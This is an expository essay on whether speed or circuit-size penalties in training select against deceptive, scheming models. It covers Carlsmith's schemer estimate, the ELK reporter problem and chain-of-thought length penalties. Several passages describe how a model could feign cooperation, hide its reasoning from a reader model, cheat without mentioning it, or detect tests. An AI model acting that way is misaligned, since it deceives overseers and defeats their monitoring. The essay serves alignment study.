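The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but takes more time. Suppose the honest program needs 2,000 bits to store the rewarded goal, while the deceptive one needs 100 bits for its own goal and the extra planning code. The task takes either program a billion steps, and the deceptive program takes another billion to decide to play along and rederive the rewarded goal. These figures are invented, and the table leaves out the length of the parts the programs share.

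| Penalty | Honest (bits) | Simple deceptive (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 2,000 | 100 |
| Weight of 1/t (S_Kt) | 2,030 | 131 |
| Weight of 1/t² | 2,060 | 162 |
| One bit per million steps | 3,000 | 2,100 |
| One bit per 130 steps | 7.7 million | 15.4 million |
| One bit per step | 1 billion | 2 billion |

Under S_Kt, the extra billion steps add only one bit to the deceptive program's penalty. Almost any goal takes more than one bit to store, so S_Kt strongly favors the deceptive program. It would favor the honest program only if the deceptive one ran more than about 2^1,900 times as long. The deceptive program saves 1,900 bits but runs for a billion extra steps, so a linear penalty favors the honest program if it adds more than one bit per 526,000 steps or so. Cohen's revised penalty for BoMAI is far stricter than that, at one bit per 130 steps.

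So the essay's title is right only for priors that penalise computation time heavily enough relative to program length. According to the essay, most reasonable trade-offs between the two probably favour storing a fact over rederiving it, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates before it finds the right one. The main evidence comes from chess programs, where a few years of better heuristics from human programmers can improve play as much as an exponential increase in computing power.

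This shows that stored knowledge can save a great deal of computation, but not how much weight a prior will give that saving. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger gives the human brain as an example of a system that gives it a lot of weight. The brain has a huge amount of memory but takes its steps very slowly, so it can store a fact easily, but a long chain of reasoning takes it a lot of time. He doubts that this is much of an argument for copying the brain's prior, since human values may depend on many other details that are hard-coded in the brain.

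Developers could set a hard limit on thinking time instead of choosing a rate. The essay suggests starting with a very low limit, training the network, and raising the limit a little at a time until the network performs well. Any deceptive program that succeeds within the limit has to do the honest program's work and some plotting as well, so the honest program should be the first to fit.

In the invented example, the honest program needs a billion steps and the deceptive one needs two billion, so the honest one would be found first even if the limit rose in fairly large increments. But if plotting added only 1% to the running time, the increments would have to be smaller than 1%. Performance would also have to be a clear yes or no, whereas in practice a program can usually give up a little thinking time and do slightly worse.

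A result from Jones (2021), cited in the essay, suggests that the loss could be small. In simple board games, a player with twice as much computation as its opponent wins about two thirds of the time. If the odds of winning are proportional to computation, a player that spends 1% of its time plotting still wins 49.7% of its games against an otherwise equal opponent. It would take a great many games to detect that difference in training.

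### Storing the conclusion

Hubinger objects that a deceptive program might be able to store its conclusion about what training rewards and look it up instead of rederiving it, which would remove most of the time penalty.

If the program stores this conclusion in its code, the conclusion takes as many bits as the honest program's goal. In the example above, the simple deceptive program would then need 2,100 bits, compared with 2,000 for the honest one, so its disadvantage would be length instead of time. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that training might then keep the stored conclusion, which produces the good behaviour, and remove the goal that led to it.

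The objection is much stronger if the program has memory that persists between episodes and doesn't count towards the program's length. Suppose it spends a billion steps working out the rewarded goal, writes the goal down, and uses it for a million episodes. This adds an average of 1,000 steps to each episode, a millionth of the time the task takes. The essay accepts that a speed prior may have no effect here, because training becomes essentially one long episode, and recommends that developers avoid such memory.

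A commenter replied that we can still penalize time within a long episode, for example by counting steps per chess move or per predicted word. That gives the penalty a clear meaning, but a program could plot once and reuse the result on every later move.

Another commenter doubted that rederiving the goal takes much time even without memory, because a capable planner may work out what people want while doing the task anyway. The author answered that an honest program could then save length in the same way, by storing the instruction "find out what people here want and do it" instead of the details of the rewarded goal.

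An honest customer-service chatbot, for example, has to work out that people want polite help, and then gives it. A chatbot that wants to make paperclips has to work out the same thing, but first it has to reason that it can't make many paperclips now, that it might be able to later, and that it should therefore satisfy its overseers.

The comparison now depends on how many bits it takes to direct a program towards something it already understands. If the honest program's instruction takes 50 bits, the honest program is both faster and shorter than the simple deceptive program, which takes 100 bits, so it wins under every penalty in the table. If the instruction takes 200 bits, the honest program is still faster but is 100 bits longer, instead of 1,900.

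The commenter thought that a simple goal of the program's own would still be shorter, since even in English "I want X" is shorter than an instruction to find out what others want. That may be true of the goals alone, but the deceptive program also needs code that makes it plan beyond the current task.

### Goals and the machinery that pursues them

All three programs use the same planner and differ mainly in its goal. A commenter called this the essay's most doubtful assumption, because nobody knows how to train general abilities without building in goals. A real network might have learned thousands of habits that together move it towards some result, with no separate goal that could be replaced.

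The author replied that this strengthens the argument, because a second goal takes up even more space if a goal consists of a large pile of heuristics. This is a good reply for the fast deceptive program, which needs both goals. It's less convincing for the simple deceptive program, whose advantage depends on being able to plug a goal of a few bits into a planner. If goals can't be plugged in that way, we can't say how long that program would be, or whether it exists.

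Carlsmith describes a related advantage for honest models. A model that cares about its task directly might outperform one that does the task for some distant purpose. Carlsmith imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for money to eventually buy paperclips. The one who loves it will probably do it better, because they will have developed tastes and instincts about bricks, while the other has to rely on reasoning. But people get bored and need sleep, so the comparison may not be good evidence about models, and Carlsmith gives the argument little weight.

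The same critic gave an example that a time penalty doesn't address. Developers train an agent to protect a diamond and judge its success through cameras. The agent learns that the cameras determine its reward, and later fools them when it gets the chance. The author agreed that the essay's argument doesn't apply, because this agent learned only to satisfy the cameras and doesn't secretly pursue another goal during training. The argument also allows an honest program to store a goal that fits training but fails elsewhere, which the author still considers very worrying.

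### Spare time on easy questions

A time penalty's effect on plotting also depends on whether it applies to a program's longest or average running time. In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, Paul Colognese defines misbehaviour as any use of computation that doesn't contribute to good performance, which includes idling as well as scheming. A program that misbehaves in training therefore takes longer on average than one that does the same work and nothing else, but its longest run may be no longer.

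The earlier program answers 999 easy questions in 100 steps each and one hard question in a million steps. If it also plots for 10,000 steps on every easy question, its longest run is still a million steps, so a penalty on worst-case time stays the same. A penalty on average time would increase, because the average rises from about 1,100 steps to about 11,100.

This is a good reason to penalize average time, although it still matters how time is converted into bits. At a weight of 1/t, a tenfold increase in average time adds a penalty of only about 3.3 bits. Penalizing the average is mainly useful against programs that have to work out again on every run why they should feign cooperation.

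Colognese describes two ways to apply such a penalty to neural networks. One lets a network run several times on a question, using its earlier output as notes, while a second model predicts the minimum number of runs the question needs. The other attaches extra outputs to the network's intermediate layers and rewards it for answering early. Either way, training should favour networks that stop once they have the answer.

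A network that is already deceptive could resist this by leaving one essential part of a problem until last, so that the problem seems to need more time than it does. Colognese suggests separately training the model that sets the time limits, so that the network can't influence it. Testing for deception should also make the penalty more effective, because a deceptive program has to spend time avoiding the tests.

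### Reporting what a model knows

A similar question arises for a model that has no hidden goal but might give people the answers they expect. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a plan and forecasts what the camera will show. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. The predictor has to represent the trick in order to forecast the picture correctly, and the developers would like it to report the trick to them.

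They therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two very different reporters do equally well on these cases. A direct translator reads the answer from what the predictor has worked out. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, so it gives the wrong answer whenever the video would fool that person.

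Penalizing length doesn't reliably select the translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, but that model has a fixed size. The translator has to match human concepts to the predictor's variables, and if the predictor reasons in an unfamiliar way, the mapping between them could be longer than the model of the person.

Penalizing time looks more promising, but it may not favor the translator over the simulator when the predictor is large. To answer even one question, the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the whole scene, while the translator can look up a result that the predictor already has. But a predictor might have 10^13 variables, and looking up one fact could mean consulting a great many of them, whereas the simulator's work doesn't have to grow with the predictor.

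Christiano and colleagues nevertheless found this idea more promising than their earlier ones. No reasoner can draw every correct conclusion from realistic evidence, so a simulator can keep using more computation to imitate a person's best guess. The translator can reuse the predictor's work instead. This helps only if the training questions are hard enough that the simulator needs the extra time, but not so hard that a translator can't answer them. A question about an encrypted message, for example, might be too hard for both.

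"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing the reporter for the parts of the predictor's computation that it uses. A translator, which reports what the predictor knows, can stop as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. A simulator, which reports what people would believe from the video, usually has to wait until the predictor has forecast the video. The paper's counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera perfectly before deciding whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter that stops when either fact is settled therefore finishes sooner than the translator, and its answer is wrong if the thief goes on to steal the diamond.

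In this example the misleading program is faster. That can't happen among the three programs above if each deceptive program does all the honest program's work. The simulator does different work, so a time penalty can favour either reporter.

Developers could make misleading answers harder to produce by comparing the reporter's answers across many situations. A simulator would then have to keep its answers consistent with cases it hasn't seen, and telling the truth might become the quickest way to do this. But the time needed to satisfy human checks depends mostly on how people think. If the predictor is complicated enough, faking consistency could still take less time than translating.

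Hubinger is more sceptical because developers would still have to combine the time penalty with a length penalty, and would then again face the problem that the translator may be much longer than the simulator. The December 2022 review *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* also argues that the simulator could be favoured unless developers balance the two penalties very carefully.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a contest that drew 197 proposed solutions, several of which fail if human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation. One would detect the simulator by its resemblance to other models that predict people. But if simulation takes little enough computation, even a scrambled simulator that no longer resembles those models can be simpler and faster than the translator. Research on the general problem continues, and Friedl et al. (2026)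 define it formally with causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions and what it can observe affect one another.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith tried to estimate how much the extra computation needed for deception would matter for a large neural network. He uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer has to decide to play along, and it has to keep checking whether to stop. If it sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it also has to avoid getting caught.

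He expects the decision to be fairly easy and the checking to be harder. The schemer is like someone planning a coup in a police state, where the police control much of the information and keep setting traps. It may fall into a trap or miss its chance if it checks too little, but too much checking hurts its work, which training penalizes. This partly answers the objection about stored conclusions, because even if a schemer can store "do well in training", it can't store the answer to whether a new opportunity is real.

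Carlsmith supposes that a network has 1,000 layers and takes at most 10,000 sequential steps for each input. Deciding to play along takes at least ten steps, which the network must finish before it can start on its task. This decision uses about 0.1% of the computation available for the task.

The schemer's advantage is its simpler goal. Carlsmith assumes that a network with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the network. A schemer probably saves less than this, because it also has to understand honesty to fake it. It saves only the difference between directing the network towards one concept and directing it towards another. If the network has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them, so the saving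 might be around 50 parameters.

Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably counts against schemers more than the simpler goal counts in their favour. This conclusion depends on treating 1% of a network's computation as about equal in importance to 1% of its parameters. Under S_Kt, an extra 0.1% of running time adds a penalty of 0.0014 bits, which a description 50 bits shorter would easily outweigh. Even a penalty of one bit per sequential step would total only ten bits.

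Comparing shares makes more sense for a network than using either of these penalties, because its developers fix the number of layers and parameters in advance. The shares should be compared by how much performance each would add, which nobody has measured for this purpose. Carlsmith calls his calculation hazy and notes that it might not hold if a network can plot and work on its task in parallel, or if it has memory. He also thinks both effects could be too small to matter beside ordinary choices, such as when to stop training or how much space to give a model for written notes.

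The extra time that deception takes looks even smaller in models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A 100-word plan at the start of a 10,000-word chain adds 1% to its length. The 2025 essay *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* quotes Carlsmith's estimate, and its author guesses that the extra time doesn't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason by rewarding correct answers. The essay proposes testing this by training a model that already begins each chain with a short passage of scheming. The author gives a 75% chance that training on the scale of R1-Zero's wouldn't remove the passage, even with a mild penalty on length.

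The author still became less worried, lowering the estimated probability of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first AI systems that could speed up alignment research tenfold. One reason involves time indirectly, because the same parameters produce a model's quick answers and its long chains of reasoning. A model has little room to plot in a quick answer, and the character it shows there may carry over to the long chains unless training pushes hard in the other direction. The author predicts, with 80% confidence, that training a model to scheme in its long reasoning would take at least 1.5 times as many examples if it also had to behave well when answering at once.

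A critic in the discussion argued instead that R1 doesn't scheme because developers haven't yet trained models on tasks long enough to create hidden long-term goals. If so, good behaviour in quick answers is weak evidence of how models trained on much longer tasks will behave.

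## What trained networks select for

A speed prior compares programs that take different amounts of time. In ordinary neural network training, all the candidates take the same time, because developers fix the network's size before training starts and training changes only its weights.

### A fixed budget for every answer

A network produces its output in a forward pass, in which the input goes through each layer once. If a network has 100 layers and each layer takes a million multiplications, one pass takes 100 million, whether the weights encode a lookup table, an honest solution or a deceptive one. Even a weight of zero usually saves no time, because the processor still multiplies by it. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Running time doesn't affect that direction, because it stays the same when the weights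 change.

The log₂ t term from the earlier priors is the same for every setting of the weights, so it cancels out in comparisons between them. A trained network is therefore more like a predictor under a hard time limit than like S_Kt. Plotting that fits within the limit adds nothing to the penalty. It can still take up capacity that would otherwise improve the answers, which is why Carlsmith compared shares of the network. This pressure against plotting disappears if the network has spare capacity.

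Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which partly substitutes for a penalty on gates. If part of a network stays inactive on every training input, it doesn't affect the error, so only weight decay changes its weights. If decay shrinks each weight by one part in 100,000 per training step, a million steps shrink it by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. This matches the part of Christiano's removal argument that is easy to prove, and it doesn't require finding a minimal circuit. Weight decay fails to remove weights that also contribute to ordinary answers, because shrinking them would increase the error.

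Squared weights are also a poor substitute for a gate count because weight decay favours spreading a computation over many units, while a penalty on gates favours using as few as possible. If four units carry the same signal, a weight of 1/4 on each has the same effect as a weight of 1 on one of them, but the squares add up to 1/4 instead of 1.

### What random weights are likely to compute

A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* argued that priors over programs, whether they favour short programs or fast ones, are almost always a bad guide to large networks. The commenter thought the most important prior was how likely the random weights at the start of training are to produce a given function.

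The probability that random weights compute a function is closely parallel to the universal prior, which weighs a program by the chance that coin flips would spell it out. Suppose a function requires each of 1,000 weights to fall within a particular tenth of its range and doesn't depend on the others. Random weights compute it with probability 10^(−1,000), which corresponds to a description of about 3,300 bits, and the function's running time doesn't affect this probability.

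The commenter also pointed to research on extremely wide networks. As width approaches infinity, gradient descent creates almost no new features and only recombines those that the random initial weights already compute. A fast or simple circuit that is unlikely to occur in those weights would then have almost no effect on the output, however well it predicts. Real networks have finite width and do learn features, so this limit is only suggestive. The commenter proposed programming some circuits into a network by hand, setting the remaining weights at random, and testing whether training uses the circuits. If it does, developers could favour particular solutions directly.

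Reusing weights greatly changes the odds. To update a cell in Conway's Game of Life, a network can add 2 for each live neighbour and 1 if the cell itself is alive. The cell is alive at the next tick if the total is 5, 6 or 7. Four simple units can test for this, and the whole rule takes 44 numbers. The table shows how many numbers a network needs to run a grid of a million cells for 1,000 ticks.

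| Where the network reuses weights | Numbers to set |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 44 billion |
| Across cells | 44,000 |
| Across cells and ticks | 44 |

Reuse acts as a preference for short descriptions, because a rule that applies everywhere needs to be right only once. The first row illustrates why Christiano thought networks without reuse were probably benign. Taylor notes in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* that sufficiently large convolutional networks, which reuse weights across positions in an image, share the problem of Solomonoff induction because they can simulate something like the Game of Life.

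The "sufficiently large" condition is hard to meet. In 1,000 ticks, a signal in the Game of Life can travel at most 1,000 cells, and no civilization has time to evolve. Reuse matters more for simpler agents. If a network can apply the same planning routine in many places, it needs only one set of weights for that routine, even when the routine helps with many tasks.

Christiano's reassurance was an informal opinion, and it doesn't apply to today's language models. Most of them are transformers, which apply the same weights at every position in a text and again for every word they generate.

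### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Even if developers wanted the smallest circuit for a task, training probably couldn't find it. Complexity theorists study this as the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, or MCSP. Given a number s and a truth table, which lists a function's output for every possible input, the task is to decide whether any circuit with at most s gates computes the function. The earlier circuit that detects whether exactly one of two bits is 1 has the truth table 0110. If we count AND, OR and NOT gates, the answer for this table is yes when s is 4 and no when s is 3.

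A proposed circuit is easy to check. For a function of 20 bits, we run the circuit on all of the roughly one million inputs and compare the results with the truth table. This puts MCSP in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. But a circuit of 1,000 gates on 20 inputs takes about 22,000 bits to describe, so there are up to 2^22,000 candidates. Jacot notes in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (2025) that no known algorithm does much better than trying them all.

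The best reason to think that MCSP has no fast algorithm comes from cryptography. *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size* (Allender, Ilango and Vafa, 2021) explains that a polynomial-time algorithm for MCSP would rule out secure one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern encryption depends on them. We can use a one-way function to build small circuits whose truth tables look random. Truly random tables almost never have small circuits, since there are 2^1,048,576 tables for 20-bit functions and at most about 2^22,000 of them have circuits of 1,000 gates. A fast test for circuit size would therefore distinguish the tables that only look random from truly random ones.

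Even a very crude test could do this kind of damage. Allender and colleagues point out that many of the hardness results hold even if a method only has to tell tiny circuits from enormous ones. For a function of 1,000 input bits, that can mean telling a circuit of about a thousand gates from one of 2^900.

Theorists would also like to prove that MCSP is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. A proof using the usual kind of reduction would also show that some problems solvable in exponential time have no fast, error-free randomized algorithm. Allender and colleagues considered that consequence likely to be true but beyond what the techniques available in 2021 could prove, so the lack of an NP-hardness proof is only weak evidence that MCSP is easy.

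Training differs from MCSP because developers never have the complete truth table. *NP-Hardness of Circuit Minimization for Multi-Output Functions* (Ilango, Loff and Oliveira, 2020) discusses a version closer to training, called Partial-MCSP. Its input is a list of examples with their correct answers, and the question is whether a circuit of at most s gates gets them all right. Partial-MCSP is known to be NP-hard. The paper also shows that anyone who could answer the question quickly could find the circuit quickly.

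Christiano's definition of solving a problem includes fitting a set of examples exactly. Given N examples, let the distribution D be uniform over them, and let the reward R be 1/N for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A circuit's expected reward is then positive if it gets every example right and negative otherwise. Finding the smallest circuit that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, so finding the smallest circuit that solves a problem in Christiano's sense is also NP-hard in general.

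The main theorem of Ilango and colleagues is that finding the smallest circuit for a function with several outputs, as most networks have, is also NP-hard under randomized reductions when the complete truth table is given. Having several outputs matters because a circuit can share gates between them. For example, multiplying two n × n matrices of bits produces n² outputs, each of which needs at least on the order of n gates. Computing them separately would take at least on the order of n³ gates, but known methods that share gates use far fewer.

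The original problem, MCSP, which has one output and a complete table, remains open. Jackman's *simple circuit extensions XOR PTIME* listed its NP-completeness as unknown in March 2026. In a paper revised in 2025, Ilango gave perhaps the strongest evidence so far that MCSP is NP-complete, by proving it for an idealized setting in which circuits can consult a random function. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) proved that a form of learning small circuits from examples is NP-hard, but only under two unproven assumptions, one of which is that programs can be securely obfuscated. AI has settled many open problems in the field, but the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the company's results as of October 7, doesn't list circuit minimization among its 40 topics in theoretical computer science.

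One AI result did weaken the case for hardness: in October 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from clauses of three variables can be true, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In July, *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) had relied on it to show that circuits without NOT gates are hard to learn. The consequences that researchers drew from the hypothesis now need new proofs, though they may still be true, as Lance Fortnow observes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity.

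The new algorithm doesn't seem to help with circuit minimization itself. The obvious way to turn MCSP into a logical formula uses a variable for each gate's output on each input. For 1,000 gates and a million inputs, that makes a billion variables. Even if the algorithm reduced the exponent a thousandfold, it would take 2^1,000,000 steps, far more than the 2^22,000 candidates in the plain search.

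NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which was still an open question in December 2026. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow notes that P could differ from NP while neural networks work well on the problems people care about. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* similarly expects restricted learning tasks to be easier than the general ones. The hardness results therefore give good reason to doubt that any practical training method always finds the smallest circuit, but they don't establish how far a network trained on ordinary data falls short of it.

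### How close networks might come

Jacot argues that training might come fairly close. He studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, and asks how many connections we could delete without changing the network's output by more than some small amount ε.

Each weight gets a score equal to its size multiplied by how strongly the output depends on it, and R is the sum of the scores. We then delete connections at random, but spare those with high scores more often. By a rough calculation, keeping about R²/ε² connections is enough to hold the error in the output to about ε. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, whether the network started with a million or a trillion.

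A circuit can imitate the pruned network using roughly as many gates as there are connections left, ignoring logarithmic factors. A network with a low R therefore contains a small circuit. Jacot proves this for a more complicated version of R, and also proves a partial converse, that functions with small circuits have networks with a low R. But translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates. If the smallest circuit has a million gates, the one found by minimizing R is only guaranteed to have at most about a trillion gates, ignoring constants.

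This is far too loose for the removal argument. In the earlier example, an agent used 100,000 of a circuit's million gates to decide whether to cooperate. A trillion gates could hold ten million copies of that reasoning.

The theory also leaves out gradient descent. Jacot concentrates on functions that are hard to approximate, for which halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. He estimates from published measurements that language models are far inside this range, with halving the error taking about 260,000 times as many gates. For such functions, an average of several functions with small circuits also has a fairly small circuit. This property, a form of convexity, might keep gradient descent from getting stuck, and Jacot hopes to use it to prove that training finds a nearly minimal circuit. So far he has proved only what minimizing R would achieve, but developers minimize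 error, often with weight decay.

A proof that covered every Boolean function would run into the cryptographic barrier. The square of a thousand gates is far smaller than 2^900, so a fast method with Jacot's guarantee could distinguish functions that need a thousand gates from functions that need 2^900, and so break one-way functions. The proof would have to depend on some property of the functions that people train networks on. Smoothness is one candidate, because R measures it along with circuit size. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold takes very few gates, but no network with a low R reproduces the jump exactly.

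The score's implications for safety depend on which inputs it covers. The simple version averages over some distribution of inputs. If that is the training distribution, a connection that never affects an answer in training scores zero, however large its weight. Pruning would delete that connection, but minimizing the score does not push training to remove it. Jacot's proofs use a version that takes the largest values over a whole range of inputs, so a rarely used trigger can raise the score.

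### The size of the network and the size of the solution

An older argument treats the size of the network as if it were the size of the solution. It relies on double descent, a pattern seen when researchers train networks of increasing size on the same data. Performance on new data first improves with size, then worsens as the networks overfit. It is worst when a network is just large enough to fit all the training data, and improves again beyond that size. Hubinger reasoned in 2022 that a speed prior selects the fastest model that fits the data, which would be the one at this worst point.

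A commenter replied that these experiments vary the width of the networks, and that networks of equal depth run at about the same speed. Doubling the width of a 50-layer network gives each layer about four times as many weights, but the signal still goes through 50 layers. Hubinger had already allowed for this in the essay, writing that the argument seems right for total computation but not for depth, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. This defence covers penalties on depth but not those on circuit size.

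Even for circuit size, the argument seems weaker now than it did in 2022. The smallest network that gradient descent can fit to some data may be much larger than the smallest circuit that fits them, and a network with a trillion weights can contain a small circuit if R is low. Double descent is useful evidence about how large a network to train. The bouncing spheres example, in which the smallest circuit leaves out distant collisions, is a better reason to worry about how minimal circuits generalize.

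### Searching within a single pass

Hubinger's counterexample requires a circuit that searches for a policy while it runs, and a fixed number of layers makes that difficult. The search in the earlier example takes 1,200 steps to test each of 1,000 programs. If every step needs a layer, a network with 100 layers can't finish testing even one. It could test many programs in parallel, but only if each test fits into 100 layers, and each test would need its own weights unless the network could reuse them. Rules of thumb that lead directly to a good answer make better use of the same layers, so there is little reason to expect gradient descent to favour a search.

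The argument against inner search is about typical tasks and present architectures, while Hubinger's is about the worst case. Its "search" means generating options and scoring them, whereas Hubinger's term can cover almost any general method for solving problems. A network could solve unfamiliar problems well without listing any options, and its solution could still have a goal that nobody intended.

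Replacing gate count with weight decay doesn't remove the worst case. Hubinger's merging step doesn't depend on how we rank the solutions, so it also applies to the network with the smallest squared weights. The doubtful part is still his first assumption, that the winning solution learns by searching.

### When the running time varies

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have no fixed running time. The network runs again for each word, with the same weights, and takes everything it has written so far as input. If it has 100 layers and writes 10,000 words, up to a million layers of computation can separate the question from the answer, although the network's description is no longer than before. This makes it feasible to search by trying one candidate after another. Because the network runs in a loop, as a program can and a circuit can't, the arguments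 about speed priors fit a reasoning model better than they fit a single pass.

Developers can penalize this computation by subtracting a little from the reward for each word. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each word reduces the reward by 0.00001 points. A chain of 10,000 words then loses 0.1 points, of which a 100-word plan to feign cooperation accounts for 0.001 points. Training slightly favours leaving the plan out if it has no effect on the answer, but favours keeping it if thinking about what the graders want raises the chance of a right answer by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

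This is a linear penalty on computation. The speed prior S_Kt trades computation steps against bits of description, but here every chain comes from the same weights, so the penalty trades words against accuracy and does not reward a shorter description.

A penalty on the length of written reasoning also misses whatever the network works out within a forward pass, since every pass of the same network takes about the same computation. A deceptive model that decides to cooperate for now without writing out a plan would be unaffected. The penalty could even push some reasoning out of the text and into the layers, where overseers would find it harder to read.

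Penalizing the content of a model's reasoning works differently from penalizing its length. Suppose a second model reads each chain of thought and subtracts a point if it mentions cheating. The first model can avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it, in a chain of the same length. If its written plans disappear, that shows that training can change what a model writes, but it doesn't test the idea behind speed priors. To test that idea, researchers would have to vary the penalty per word, ignore the content, and measure how the model behaves when it appears to be unobserved. They would also need to compare models of similar ability, because a large penalty could reduce deception merely by making a model worse at everything.

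A deceptive model also has to check whether it is still being tested, and Carlsmith expected this to take more computation than the decision to play along. When a test is obvious, the check may take very little computation. Language models sometimes remark during safety tests that the situation looks artificial. At the penalty rate above, a 20-word remark loses 0.0002 points, and noticing the test without saying so would add no penalty. A carefully built test could be much harder to recognize, and a model that acts on a mistaken guess reveals itself. Planning around a test also requires much more than noticing it. An honest model that understands its situation well would notice the same signs, so these remarks are some evidence of how much computation deception takes, but very little evidence of how often training produces it.
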